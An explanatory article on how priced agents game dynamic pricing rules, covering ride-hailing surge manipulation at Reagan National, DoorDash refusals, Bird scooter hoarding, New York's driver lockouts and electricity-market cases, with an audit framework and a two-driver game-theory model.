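# How Dynamic Pricing Rules Are Gamed: Finding, Measuring and Reducing the Weakness

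## How prices that respond to supply work, and how drivers raised one at a Washington airport

Dynamic pricing means setting a price by a rule that responds to current supply and demand. Airlines, hotels and electricity suppliers did this before smartphone apps made it common. The best-known example now is ride hailing, in which companies such as Uber and Lyft use apps to match passengers with drivers who use their own cars and choose their own hours. When riders outnumber available drivers in an area, the company raises the fare and usually the driver's pay. Uber calls this surge pricing, and the term fits any rule that raises a price when measured demand exceeds measured supply.

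A pricing rule has no direct access to how many drivers would be willing to take a passenger, so it uses signals, which are measured quantities such as the number of drivers online. Drivers are the priced agents, meaning that the rule sets their pay, and each of them can change the number online by tapping a phone. In May 2019, a Washington television station reported that drivers at an airport were doing this together several times a night.

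### What the moving price is for

A fixed fare gives a platform no good way to decide who gets a car when there are too few. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, compares two nights in New York. After a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden on March 21, 2015, the number of people opening the app nearby rose to as much as four times its normal level. The fare multiplier ranged from 1 to 1.8 for over an hour. Requests rose much less than app openings because many people saw the price and waited or left some other way. The number of active drivers in the area as much as doubled, and the average wait was 2.6 minutes. On New Year's morning 2015, a technical fault switched off surge pricing across the city for 26 minutes. The fare dropped from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate, riders took the available cars, and the share of requests that ended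 in a trip fell steeply.

Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber, and this comparison covers only two nights. It is better evidence that surge pricing rations rides than that it draws more drivers, because, as Hall and colleagues point out, drivers may have come for the concert crowd rather than the surge. In an outside study, *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) ran 43 simulated copies of the rider app in San Francisco and Manhattan for four weeks. They also found that surge prices had a small positive effect on the number of cars and a large negative effect on demand. Most surges in their data lasted less than five minutes, too short for a driver across town to arrive, which probably explains part of the difference.

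Raising fares when few cars are idle also helps prevent long drives to pickups. When idle cars are scarce, the nearest one may be far from the rider, and its driver spends time getting there without a passenger. That leaves fewer idle cars for the next request. Earnings fall, some drivers go home, and the next pickup is even farther away. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025) calls this a "wild goose chase". An earlier version, *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (2017), found that cancellations and waiting times in Manhattan jumped at the hours and places with few idle cars where its model predicted the failure. A permanently high fare would also prevent the problem, but would needlessly turn riders away at quiet times. Uber could instead refuse some requests or limit how far it sends a car, but riders would then get an unreliable service or a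 queue of unknown length.

Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, estimated that surge pricing raised total welfare by 2.15% of gross revenue compared with a uniform price level chosen by Uber. Riders gained 3.57%, drivers lost 0.98%, and Uber's current profits fell by 0.50%. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women. An October 2020 draft of the paper, which used Uber's records from Houston (Castillo, 2020), attributes part of the drivers' loss to average prices. Without surge pricing, Uber would have to keep the fare fairly high at all hours to avoid the matching failure, and drivers would collect that fare at all hours. Houston had no second ride-hailing platform at the time, so the figures may not carry over to cities where Uber and Lyft compete.

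### From a count of drivers to a fare

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, write the fare as a sum of two parts:

price = base fare + surge(D, S)

D is demand and S is supply. The base fare works like a taxi meter, with a fixed fee, an amount per minute and an amount per mile. It rises in heavy traffic because the trip takes longer. The surge part depends on the imbalance between riders and drivers. Uber shows drivers a multiplier in some cities and an added amount or a single upfront fare in others, according to its *How surge pricing works*. The multiplier fits the same formula, since 1.5 times a $13 base fare is $13 plus a surge of $6.50.

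The real function is a company secret. For illustration Schröder and colleagues use a simple one, in which the surge is zero as long as there are at least as many drivers as riders, and otherwise

surge = maximum surge × (D − S) / D

In an invented example, there are 100 riders and 100 drivers, the maximum surge is $20, and the surge starts at zero. If 60 drivers log off, the supply S falls to 40 and the surge rises to $20 × 60/100, or $12. The number of riders and the number of cars nearby have not changed.

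In each update of such a rule, the platform first collects its signals. Uber says the primary ones are driver availability and rider demand, and that it also uses forecasts. It measures these signals within small zones, which in the Houston data were hexagons about 400 meters across. The rule then calculates a surge for each zone. A rider who enters a pickup point and a destination sees the resulting fare and an estimated pickup time. If the rider requests the trip, the app offers it to the nearest available driver, who has a few seconds to accept before the offer passes to the next nearest. Castillo describes this sequence for 2017, when drivers did not learn the destination until the passenger was in the car.

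The airport drivers took advantage of the delay between the fare calculation and a driver's acceptance of a trip. Suppose the 60 drivers in the example log back on ten seconds after the update. Until the next calculation, riders still see a fare based on 40 drivers, and any of the 100 can accept a trip at that fare.

Several settings and two ideas from economics determine how much such a gap is worth:

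- The update interval is the time between two recalculations of the price. Chen and colleagues measured five minutes in 2015. In Houston two years later more than 99% of the updates came 100 to 140 seconds apart, as Castillo (2020) noted in a January draft.
- A rate limit is the most that the price may rise or fall per unit of time. With a limit of $2 per update, a surge that the formula puts at $12 takes six updates to arrive.
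- A threshold is the signal value at which the rule switches to a different price. If a rule adds $5 whenever fewer than ten drivers are online, the departure of one driver out of ten is worth $5 to the other nine.
- A cap is the highest price, or the highest surge amount, that the rule may set. Uber caps the surge in an area during major emergencies, for example.
- A floor is the lowest. In the formula above the surge has a floor of zero, so a crowd of idle drivers cannot push the fare below the base fare.
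- Price elasticity is the percentage by which demand changes when the price rises by one percent. If a 10% higher fare cuts requests by 5%, the elasticity is −0.5, and economists call demand that weak in its response "inelastic".
- A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing only its own. Two drivers might both earn more by logging off together, yet if whichever one logs off alone loses the customer to the other, both staying online is a Nash equilibrium.

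Elasticity limits what drivers can gain, because they earn nothing from a surge if the higher price drives riders away. Castillo found that riders in Houston responded very little to price in the short run, and suggested that people request rides when they are pressed for time, with a flight to catch or an appointment to keep. Someone who has just landed with luggage may be in a similar position, though they have other options if the airport has a taxi line and a train.

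### Reagan National Airport, May 2019

Ride-hailing drivers wait for passengers in a parking lot outside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. According to *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, the report by local ABC station WJLA that made their fare manipulation public, 120 to 150 drivers would fill the lot ahead of the evening rush, sometimes waiting for hours. Several times a night, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two, which raised the price, then switched them back on and locked in the higher fare.

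The drivers timed this to arriving flights. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) quotes one driver from the broadcast as saying that they knew when every plane landed and turned the apps off five minutes before. The surges that followed were worth $10, $12 and sometimes $19. An absence of two minutes that begins five minutes before a landing ends before anyone has left the plane, so either the drivers secured the surge before passengers requested rides or some of the absences ran longer.

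Live and Let's Fly, a travel blog that quotes more of the broadcast, reports that drivers stood at the corners of the lot to pass along the word to log off while one person watched the surge. They usually logged back on when it reached about $13. Gizmodo's *Are Uber and Lyft Drivers Gaming Surge Pricing* adds that the watcher followed the price on a different app and told the others when to come back. One driver, asked whether everyone took part, said yes, 100 percent. That is hard to believe literally for a lot of 150 people, but a driver who stayed online would have taken the next passenger at the ordinary fare, and the drivers didn't think a ride from the airport was worth taking at that fare.

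The drivers complained about their pay, telling WJLA that Uber was taking 35% to 40% of what passengers paid and that nobody held the company to account. The Points Guy's *Here's Why Uber and Lyft Drivers Are Purposely Surging Prices* (2019) reports that they gave examples of earning $4 for a ride from the airport in rush-hour traffic, and quotes the organizer as saying that with the surge everybody got "what we think we should be getting paid". The same article puts the companies' usual share at around 25%, though it can be higher or lower. Lyft answered that its drivers earned over $20 an hour on average and that hourly earnings had risen 7% in two years. A spokeswoman for the Independent Drivers Guild told Salon's *Uber is upset that its underpaid drivers are gaming the app* (2019) that app drivers in Washington made as little as $5 an hour. Both hourly figures could be true, since one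 is an average and the other a worst case, particularly if only one subtracts fuel and wear on the car. Neither side published figures for the drivers in that lot.

Uber said the practice was "neither widespread or permissible" and that the company had technical safeguards against it. Lyft said that it took allegations of fraudulent behavior very seriously, that such behavior broke its community guidelines, and that drivers could lose their accounts. Gizmodo reported that Lyft was also talking to the airport. In June, WJLA reported that drivers from around the country had told similar stories, but the station had found no evidence of the practice at Dulles or Baltimore-Washington, Washington's other two large airports.

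Nearly everything in these articles comes from one station's interviews with anonymous drivers, who also supplied the dollar amounts. Later evidence supports the drivers' account. Schröder and colleagues collected prices at the airport a few weeks afterwards and found repeated short surges in the evening, and a limit on the maximum surge followed the reports.

Chen and colleagues had already warned in 2015 that groups of drivers might collude to exploit Uber's pricing. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) describes how drivers respond to "algorithmic management" (supervision by software). They guess at what the system is doing, resist its instructions, switch to rival apps, and sometimes game the system. The research drew on interviews in New York and London and on 1,012 posts from the forum Uberpeople.com, according to Warwick Business School's *Uber drivers found to be fighting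 back against their algorithmic management*. In one exchange, a driver told the others to stay logged off until the surge came. Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week.

Forum posts show what drivers meant to do, but not whether a price moved or how many people followed the advice. The study also describes how isolated drivers come to act together. *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (Solman, 2017) quotes the researchers' description of drivers sharing their theories of the system online and other drivers echoing them until there was an urge to act. At the airport, drivers used a parking lot to coordinate.

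### Responding, refusing and gaming

The platform's records look the same whatever a driver's reason for switching off the app. Some drivers go home because the fare is too low, or drive across town because it is higher there, and the platform wants them to respond to the price in this way. Others log off in protest, as Uber and Lyft drivers in many countries did for part or all of May 8, 2019, over pay and working conditions, about a week before the airport story broke. A strike can also raise the price, but the strikers do not collect the higher fares. WTOP's *DC-area strike organizers aren't expecting great disruptions to Uber, Lyft commutes* (2019) pointed out that a good turnout would mean a bonus for the drivers who kept working.

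Gaming is changing a signal in order to change the price, when the conditions the signal represents have not changed. The drivers in the lot were withholding, which means they could supply rides but made themselves appear unavailable so that the price would rise. This produced an induced shortage, in which the count of drivers online fell while the drivers stayed in the lot. One test for gaming is whether a driver would still log off if the price did not depend on how many drivers were online. A driver who was going home or on strike still would, but the drivers at the airport would have no reason to.

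The test gives a less clear answer when a driver decides alone to skip ordinary fares and wait for a surge. In a lot of 150 cars, one driver's absence hardly changes the price, and the choice is much like refusing badly paid work. At a quiet station with three cars, it could raise the price a good deal, and the driver may well know that.

Uber's rules make a similar distinction, but not a clear one. In 2019 the company told drivers that they would not permanently lose their accounts for turning down trips, but that any attempt to game the system counted as fraud. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) still lists "disrupting or manipulating the normal functioning" of the platform as fraudulent, but its examples are unauthorized devices, apps and programs, whereas drivers log off with a button in Uber's own app. Drive United, an informal union of drivers, told Youn that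 its members were working together within the companies' terms to cover their basic needs. The drivers say they are recovering lost pay, while the companies call the practice fraud. Uber admitted to WJLA that it can be difficult to tell the practice from a real shortage, though Zalmanson assumed that a company with Uber's data might well know when a surge "feels produced".

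## Finding the measurements that the priced agents can move

An audit of a pricing rule starts with a list of every signal the rule uses. For each signal, the auditor records who can change it, what they give up to do so, how quickly they can undo the change, and who pays for the result. For the count of drivers online at Reagan National, the auditor would have recorded that any driver could change it with one tap, that doing so meant a minute or two of waiting, that logging back on undid it, and that riders paid.

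Some signals are easy to leave off the list. Uber's count of drivers in a zone, for example, also depends on the location each phone reports. Uber's forecasts probably depend on past counts, so drivers who lower the count every Friday evening may also change the forecast for the next Friday. Other rules respond to a refused offer, an item that nobody has collected yet, or a company's own report of its workers' hours.

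The auditor should also write down what the rule leaves out. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) models drivers who log off together and return when the price has risen. In the model, the platform sets its price without counting the drivers waiting offline, while the drivers know how many there are. If the platform could count them too, logging off would not move the price.

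### Refused deliveries and hidden scooters

DoorDash, an American food delivery company, offers each order to one driver at a time at a stated pay. If the driver refuses, DoorDash offers the order to someone else. It raises the pay on orders that drivers keep refusing, so drivers can influence pay by refusing. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that members of a Facebook group called #DeclineNow urged one another to refuse anything below about $7. Yu and colleagues mention the campaign as an example of collective gaming outside ride hailing.

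Drivers lost little by refusing offers. DoorDash did not remove them for a low acceptance rate, though it reserved some privileges for drivers who accepted most offers. DoorDash paid the higher amount, and the customer waited longer for the food.

But a driver who refuses a $3 order gives it up, and any later increase goes to whoever accepts it. The airport drivers didn't have this problem, since they could all log back on and take a trip at the higher fare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order starts at $3 and rises by 50 cents with each refusal, so it takes eight refusals to reach $7. If nine in ten nearby drivers are holding out for $7, and the order reaches drivers at random, the chance that the first eight all refuse is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If only half are holding out, the chance is 0.4%. #DeclineNow had tens of thousands of members, a small share of DoorDash's drivers, so the tactic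 probably worked best in towns where members made up most of the drivers on the road. A driver can also gain by refusing alone, because it saves time and gas for better orders, but that would be true even if refusals never raised the pay.

Bird, which rents out electric scooters, had a similar problem with the people who charged the scooters' batteries. In 2018 it paid freelance "chargers" to collect scooters in the evening, charge them at home and put them back on the street by 7 a.m. A charger found a scooter on a map and "captured" it in the app, which released the wheels and took the scooter off the map. According to VICE's *The Gig Economy Workers Who Power the Scooter Ridesharing Craze*, Bird paid $5 to $20 per scooter, depending on its location and how many scooters were available at that moment.

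Bloomberg Opinion's *The Thrill of the Bird Hunt* (2018), whose writer took the job in Los Angeles, describes how a couple of neighbors exploited these payments by bringing scooters indoors without capturing them. They either rented the scooters for a moment or carried them with the wheels locked. They plugged the scooters in immediately, but the map still showed them as waiting for collection. After about 11 p.m., the bounty rose from $5 to at least $7. Around 4 a.m., when chargers could start putting scooters back, the neighbors captured theirs and got paid when they released them.

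The hoarders were going to charge those scooters anyway, so hiding them cost almost nothing and raised the pay for each by at least $2, or 40%. For ten scooters, that is at least $20 more a night. The writer, who hid none, charged 32 scooters over 13 days and earned $168.73, about $5.27 each.

One charger told VICE that hoarders stashed scooters, waited for others to mark them as missing, and held on until the bounties increased. There is better evidence that this raised a scooter's bounty by $2 than by $15. In principle the bounty might have risen towards $20, but the Bloomberg Opinion column describes $20 scooters as rare and long gone by the time anyone got there, and the only increase it reports for hidden scooters is to $7 or more.

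Hoarding made other chargers waste time and gas searching for scooters that were inside apartment buildings. Bird told VICE that it had heard some reports of hoarding and was working to stop scooters from leaving the streets when they shouldn't. Its app also logged battery levels, which hoarders would have found harder to fake because a scooter lying in the street doesn't gain charge. If Bird had raised the bounty only for scooters whose batteries stayed low, hoarders would have had to leave them unplugged for most of the night and could not have returned them fully charged by morning.

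### False requests and false locations

Most surge rules also depend on demand, and customers can make false requests without charge if cancellation is free. In January 2014, Uber employees in New York ordered and canceled more than 100 rides from a smaller rival, Gett, over three days. Uber conceded that the tactic had been too aggressive and said it had wanted the drivers' contact details to recruit them. That August, CNN reported Lyft's claim that 177 Uber employees had ordered and canceled about 5,560 Lyft rides since October 2013. Uber denied it and accused Lyft's drivers and employees of canceling 12,900 trips on Uber.

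A false request can move a price more than a driver logging off, because it adds a rider and occupies a driver. Under the simple surge formula from the previous section, with 100 riders, 100 drivers and a maximum surge of $20, if ten drivers log off, the surge is $20 × 10/100, or $2. If instead ten people send false requests and each one occupies a driver, the formula uses 110 riders and 90 drivers, and the surge is $20 × 20/110, or $3.64.

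In the 2014 cases, the aim seems to have been to recruit drivers and waste a rival's time. The people who sent the requests were not going to drive anyone, so they would have gained nothing from a higher fare. But drivers with spare phones could send such requests and then collect the higher fare, and an auditor should assume that some will try wherever canceling is free.

Drivers can also fake their phone's location to appear inside a distant surge zone. This changes the count of drivers in both zones, as well as the driver's own chance of getting a well-paid trip. In 2021, federal prosecutors in Massachusetts charged members of a ring that rented out fraudulent driver accounts, and alleged that the ring also used location-faking software to increase what the companies paid. Faking a location is riskier for a driver than switching off an app, because it requires unauthorized software, which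 Uber's policy lists as fraud, and because the platform can detect a phone that appears to jump five miles in a second.

### How New York's pay formula rewarded lockouts

In New York City the platforms did the gaming. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses taxis and ride-hailing cars, sets the minimum that Uber and Lyft must pay a driver for each trip, so here the companies are the priced agents. The minimum is higher when drivers spend more of their time without a passenger. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) sets out the calculation that applied until that year:

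utilization rate = hours with a passenger / all hours logged in

minimum pay = (miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) / utilization rate

Drivers' logged-in hours include time spent waiting for a trip and driving to the pickup. If drivers spend half of those hours with passengers, a trip whose miles and minutes come to $20 must pay $20/0.5, or $40. The extra $20 covers the time before the passenger got in.

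The commission used one utilization rate for the whole industry. Each January, it calculated the actual rate for the previous calendar year. If that rate was at least 53%, the formula used 58% for the following year. If it was below 53%, the formula used the actual rate starting March 1.

Suppose drivers log 100 hours and spend 52 of them with passengers. The utilization rate is 52%, and the next year the companies must pay at least $20/0.52, or $38.46, for a $20 trip. Suppose instead that the companies keep drivers off the apps for two of the 48 hours without passengers, and the drivers still carry the same passengers. The utilization rate becomes 52/98, or 53.1%. The formula then uses 58%, and the minimum for the same trip is $34.48. The companies have cut the minimum by 10% for a year by removing 2% of the logged hours.

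The industry was close to this threshold. Its utilization rate was 53.3% from May 2023 to April 2024, the last twelve months without lockouts. A 0.6% increase in logged hours, with no extra trips, would have taken it below 53%. The rule already favored the companies, because dividing by 58% instead of the actual 53.3% made pay about 8% lower.

In May 2024 Uber began locking drivers out of its app, and Lyft followed, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. The companies had also restricted access in 2019. Bloomberg News' *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024) reported in June that some drivers said their pay had fallen by as much as half. The minimum applies to trips, so an idle hour costs the companies nothing that day, but it lowers the year's utilization rate, which can raise the minimum for every trip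 from the following March. Documented's *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (2024) describes the lockouts as a way to avoid paying for waiting time, which is true only in this indirect sense.

The ride-hailing companies said at first that they were restricting drivers' access to their apps when few riders wanted trips. There was no public information about how often these lockouts happened, so Bloomberg built a WhatsApp tool and gathered screenshots from nearly 900 drivers, according to GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts*. Bloomberg found that they occurred at virtually all hours. The Online Journalism Awards' project summary, *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*, adds that the companies had called lockouts rare and that reporters interviewed 118 drivers. It also reports that hundreds of lockouts happened near surge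 zones, and some during hours when Uber had told drivers they could work.

Drivers who send in screenshots are not a random sample, so their screenshots can't establish what share of all drivers lost access on a given day. But low demand does not explain lockouts beside a surge zone, because a surge zone has too few drivers by the company's own measure. Those lockouts may also have raised fares for riders.

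In July 2024 the city announced an agreement under which Uber would phase out the lockouts, aiming to end them by early September, as long as Lyft kept its own utilization rate above an agreed level, according to City Limits. Uber had reason to insist on that condition, because drivers locked out of one app switch to the other and wait there, which pushes the other company towards lockouts of its own. Documented found that lockouts were still going on in September.

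In the NYC Comptroller's *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates* (2024), Brad Lander, the city's chief financial officer, asked for raw trip data to check whether the companies had inflated the utilization rate. Weeks later, his office's *Comptroller Lander & Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End* (2024) put drivers' possible losses at more than $1 billion a year. Bloomberg gave a much smaller estimate, that the companies had withheld "millions".

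A rough calculation suggests that the larger figure is high but not absurd. Uber and Lyft drivers completed about 239 million trips in 2024, so $1 billion is about $4.20 a trip. The commission's sample trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes had a minimum of $28.76 in early 2025, when the formula used a utilization rate of 58%. A minimum $4.20 higher would imply a true rate of about 50.6%, which is 2.7 points below the rate before the lockouts. That is possible if the companies had many more drivers than they needed, but neither estimate comes with the data needed to check it.

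### The companies' defense and the new rules

Uber denied the charge of manipulation. In its comments on the plan to change the formula, included in the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Proposed Rules* (2025), it said the existing rules had made the restrictions necessary. It said commission staff had predicted in October 2022 that platforms would probably limit access to keep utilization above 53%, and that the economists whose 2018 study underlies the pay rule had also foreseen the restrictions. It also argued that higher utilization helps drivers because they complete more trips per hour. Uber had kept new drivers on a waitlist since January 2024, which was the remedy the commission said it preferred.

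The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission read the 2018 study differently. The study predicted that the companies would take on fewer new drivers, line up a driver's next trip before the current one ended, and promote shared rides. Instead, by the commission's account, they kept adding drivers for years, and shared rides fell by about 95%. They then locked out drivers who had already started a shift, which was not among the responses the study listed. Uber's point about the 2022 presentation is still a fair criticism of the agency. If staff expected companies to restrict access to stay above a threshold, they had found the weakness before anyone used it and left it in place.

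None of this settles whether the lockouts were gaming. It helps to ask, as in the previous section, whether the companies would still have locked drivers out if pay had not depended on the utilization rate. Uber has more or less said that it would not have. When the commission announced in June 2025 that it planned to cut the automatic link between pay and utilization, Uber spokesperson Josh Gold said the company did not anticipate further lockouts, Transport Topics reported. Gold also said that tying pay directly to utilization had created "perverse incentives".

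The new rules took effect on August 1, 2025, and covered about 81,000 drivers, according to Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025). They changed both the signal and the companies' ability to move it:

- The formula now divides the per-minute part by a fixed 53.3% and the per-mile part by a fixed 68.5%, the share of miles that drivers travel with a passenger. The commission took both figures from the year before the lockouts.
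- The commission still publishes utilization rates, but can change the ones in the formula only by making a new rule, with public comment.
- A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day.
- Once a driver has logged on, the company must leave the app open to that driver for at least 16 hours. The period starts again after eight hours offline.
- Each failure to give notice or access carries a $500 fine.
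- The companies must report when and why a driver became unavailable, and one of the listed reasons is "supply management".

The exceptions cover missing licenses, misconduct and drivers who refuse or cancel too many trips.

Fixing the rates removes most of the reward for moving them but makes them somewhat less accurate. If drivers spend more time waiting next year, their pay will not adjust until the commission acts. Uber objected that the commission could now choose its measurement period after the fact, as it had just done, and that companies could not plan for this. But if the commission announced the period in advance, the companies would know exactly when a lockout would be profitable.

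Uber also pointed out that drivers can move the new signals. A driver could stay logged in for 16 hours with no intention of working, and if enough drivers did so, the utilization rate would fall and the commission might raise pay. This belongs in the audit, but it looks like a weaker threat than the lockouts. One idle driver among 81,000 would barely change the rate, any raise would come months later, and a company may still remove someone who keeps refusing trips. The mileage signal also belongs in the audit, because drivers can raise the share of miles driven with a passenger by parking between trips, or lower it by cruising around.

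Drivers complained that the promised 5% raise had not reached them. In comments on the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025), a follow-up measure, two of them objected that the mileage rate had dropped by 12%. The commission's *Driver Pay Rates* confirms the drop. On August 1, the minimum fell from $1.414 to $1.241 per mile and rose from $0.605 to $0.659 per minute. For the 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip, the minimum rose from $28.76 to $29.08, or about 1%. The commission calculated its 5% against 2024 rates. The minimum fell on any trip that averages more than about 19 miles per hour, so a driver who mostly does airport runs had good grounds for complaint.

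The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) describes lockouts in the past tense, as a practice companies had used to get around the minimum pay rules. It puts drivers' median gross earnings at roughly $1,100 to $1,400 a week over the preceding year, similar to earlier years but with a modest recent rise. Minimum pay rates rose with inflation on March 1, to $1.283 per mile and $0.681 per minute, according to the commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026). In budget testimony that month, the commission (2026) reported median earnings of about $61 an hour for full-time drivers before taxes and expenses, compared with $46 in 2019.

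### Power plants that planned to switch off, and a mill that switched on

Electricity regulators have made formal findings about both kinds of false signal, hidden supply and overstated demand.

Supply on a power grid has to match demand at every moment. In Britain, generators tell the grid operator in advance how much each plant will produce in each half hour, and the operator then pays some of them to change their plans. On four days in 2016, the generator InterGen indicated that plants would be off during the early evening peak. The operator, expecting a shortage, paid high prices to keep them running. Ofgem, the energy regulator, found that InterGen had sent misleading signals about its plans. In April 2020 the company agreed to pay £37 million, which included giving back about £12.8 million in profit. Consumers cover the operator's costs, including the original payments, through their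 bills.

Changing a plan on a computer costs a generator very little. The operator can't wait to see whether the plant stops, because a replacement may need hours to start. A false plan is also hard to prove, since a plant has a genuine reason to stop whenever the market price won't cover its fuel. In 2023 Ofgem added a licence condition against excessive profits by inflexible plants that schedule themselves to stop and then charge a high price to stay on. The condition allows the regulator to examine the price the plant charged instead of trying to prove what its owner intended.

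The other finding concerns demand response, in which a grid pays customers to use less electricity when supplies are tight. Nobody can measure electricity that a customer didn't use, so the program estimates a baseline, the amount the customer would normally have taken from the grid, and pays for the difference between the baseline and what the customer actually took. A customer that raises its baseline gets paid for a reduction that never happened.

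Rumford Paper Company, a mill in Maine, normally generated much of its own power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates American wholesale electricity markets, found that the mill cut its own generation and bought more from the grid while the New England program was measuring its baseline. The mill then returned to normal and collected payments for having reduced its use. In an invented example, a mill that usually buys 10 megawatts buys 50 during the baseline days. When it goes back to 10, the program pays it for a reduction of 40.

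The false baseline should have faded as ordinary days entered the average. But the program left out days on which it had accepted a customer's offer to reduce consumption, so a customer that made an offer every day at a low price could keep its false baseline. Excluding those days was reasonable in itself, since a customer that did cut back would otherwise lower its own baseline. In 2013 Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million. Later that year the federal regulator ordered another Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, to pay $5 million for similar conduct.

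### Four conditions for gaming a price

| Case | Signal | Who moved it | Cost of moving it | How they undid it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash, #DeclineNow | Refusals of an order | Drivers | The order itself, if someone else took it | Accepted the next offer | DoorDash; customers, in waiting time |
| Bird | Scooters that nobody had captured | Chargers | Almost nothing | Captured the scooter around 4 a.m. | Bird; other chargers, in time and gas |
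| Canceled rides, 2014 | Ride requests | Employees of rival companies, according to the accusations | Staff time | Canceled | Drivers who set out for nobody |
| New York lockouts | Share of logged time with a passenger | Uber and Lyft | Some lost trips; protests | Reopened the app | Drivers |
| InterGen | Planned output for the evening | A generating company | Very little | Accepted payment to keep running | Electricity consumers |
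| Rumford | Electricity bought during the baseline period | A paper mill | Extra grid power for some days | Restarted its own generation | Other users of the grid |

People made money from these rules when four things were true together.

1. **The price depends on a signal that the agents control.** New York removed this condition in 2025 when it replaced a measured utilization rate with a fixed one. Most platforms can't go that far, because a surge price that ignores the number of drivers no longer balances riders and drivers. They can look for a second measurement that is harder to fake, like the charge in a scooter's battery.

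2. **Moving the signal is cheap, and the agents can reverse it.** A driver who goes home for the night also lowers the count of drivers online, but gives up a night's pay to do it. The airport drivers gave up two minutes. Costs can change quickly when a platform adds a cancellation fee or a regulator adds a fine, so this column of the audit needs checking whenever the terms change.

3. **The agents secure the payment before the reading corrects itself.** The delay ranged from a couple of minutes at the airport to a year in New York, where one calendar year's utilization rate set the pay for the next. At Rumford the reading might never have corrected itself as long as the mill kept making offers. The canceled rides of 2014 don't meet this condition, because the people who sent the requests had no way to collect a higher fare. They did damage without profiting from the price.

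4. **One agent is large enough, or enough agents act together.** How large depends on how many others feed the same signal. Rumford's baseline measured only Rumford, so the mill needed no accomplices, and a Bird charger could hide a single scooter. Uber could shift an industry-wide average almost by itself, though it worried about what Lyft would do. Drivers at a big airport have to organize, and that is hard without a place to meet. Yu and colleagues quote one who wanted people to take turns at the entrance to the Los Angeles airport lot, holding a sign that told everyone to stay logged off until the fare reached 2.5 times the normal rate.

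## Calculating whether withholding pays

Drivers who want to move a price together must each guess what the others will do. In their study of surge pricing, Schröder and colleagues start with a two-driver game, which is small enough to solve by hand.

### Two drivers, one or two customers

Two drivers wait at the same place for an average of D customers, where D is between 1 and 2. For example, if D is 1.5, one customer comes half the time and two come the other half. Each driver can carry one customer. The platform uses the simple surge formula introduced earlier, so the surge is zero if S, the number of drivers online, is at least D, and otherwise it is maximum surge × (D − S)/D.

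Before the calculation, each driver either stays online or logs off. A driver who logs off comes back right after it and can still take a trip at the new fare, but a driver who stayed online gets the first customer. There are three outcomes:

- If both stay online, the fare is the base fare. Each driver finds a customer with probability D/2 and expects to earn D/2 × base fare.
- If one logs off, S is 1 and the fare rises part of the way. The driver who stayed online is sure of a customer at that fare. The other needs a second customer to turn up, which has probability D − 1.
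- If both log off, S is 0 and the fare is the base fare plus the maximum surge. Neither has a head start when they return, so each expects D/2 × that fare.

In this example, the base fare is $10, D is 1.5 and the maximum surge is $3. The fare is $10 with both drivers online, $11 with one and $13 with none. Each entry below is the expected pay of the driver who makes the choice on the left.

| D = 1.5, maximum surge $3 | The other stays online | The other logs off |
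|---|---|---|
| Stay online | $7.50 | $11.00 |
| Log off | $5.50 | $9.75 |

Both drivers prefer $9.75 to $7.50. But each earns more by staying online whatever the other does, so both stay online and earn $7.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Even a driver who is certain that the other will keep an agreement to log off earns more by breaking it.

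With a maximum surge of $12, the fare is $14 if one driver logs off and $22 if both do.

| D = 1.5, maximum surge $12 | The other stays online | The other logs off |
|---|---|---|
| Stay online | $7.50 | $14.00 |
| Log off | $7.00 | $16.50 |

Now each driver's best choice is to do whatever the other does. Both staying online and both logging off are Nash equilibria, in a game economists call a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Which equilibrium the drivers reach depends on trust, but a little is enough here. A driver who logs off alone loses 50 cents, and one who logs off with the other gains $2.50 over staying online, so logging off pays if the chance that the other does the same is better than one in six.

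The third case keeps the $12 surge and raises D to 1.8.

| D = 1.8, maximum surge $12 | The other stays online | The other logs off |
|---|---|---|
| Stay online | $9.00 | $15.33 |
| Log off | $12.27 | $19.80 |

Logging off is each driver's best choice whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement. A platform that looked for messages between them might find none.

Solving for the maximum surge at which each comparison changes sign gives two boundaries. If the other driver logs off, doing the same pays when

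maximum surge > base fare × D(2 − D) / (1 + (D − 1)²)

If the other driver stays online, logging off alone pays when

maximum surge > base fare × D(2 − D) / (2(D − 1)²)

With a $10 base fare and a D of 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the surge is below $6, a stag hunt between $6 and $15, and a game in which both drivers log off above $15. With a D of 1.8, the boundaries fall to $2.20 and $2.81, so even the $3 surge from the first case would make both drivers log off. In this game, a modest rise in demand can matter more than a large rise in the surge, because a driver who logs off mainly fears coming back to find no customer.

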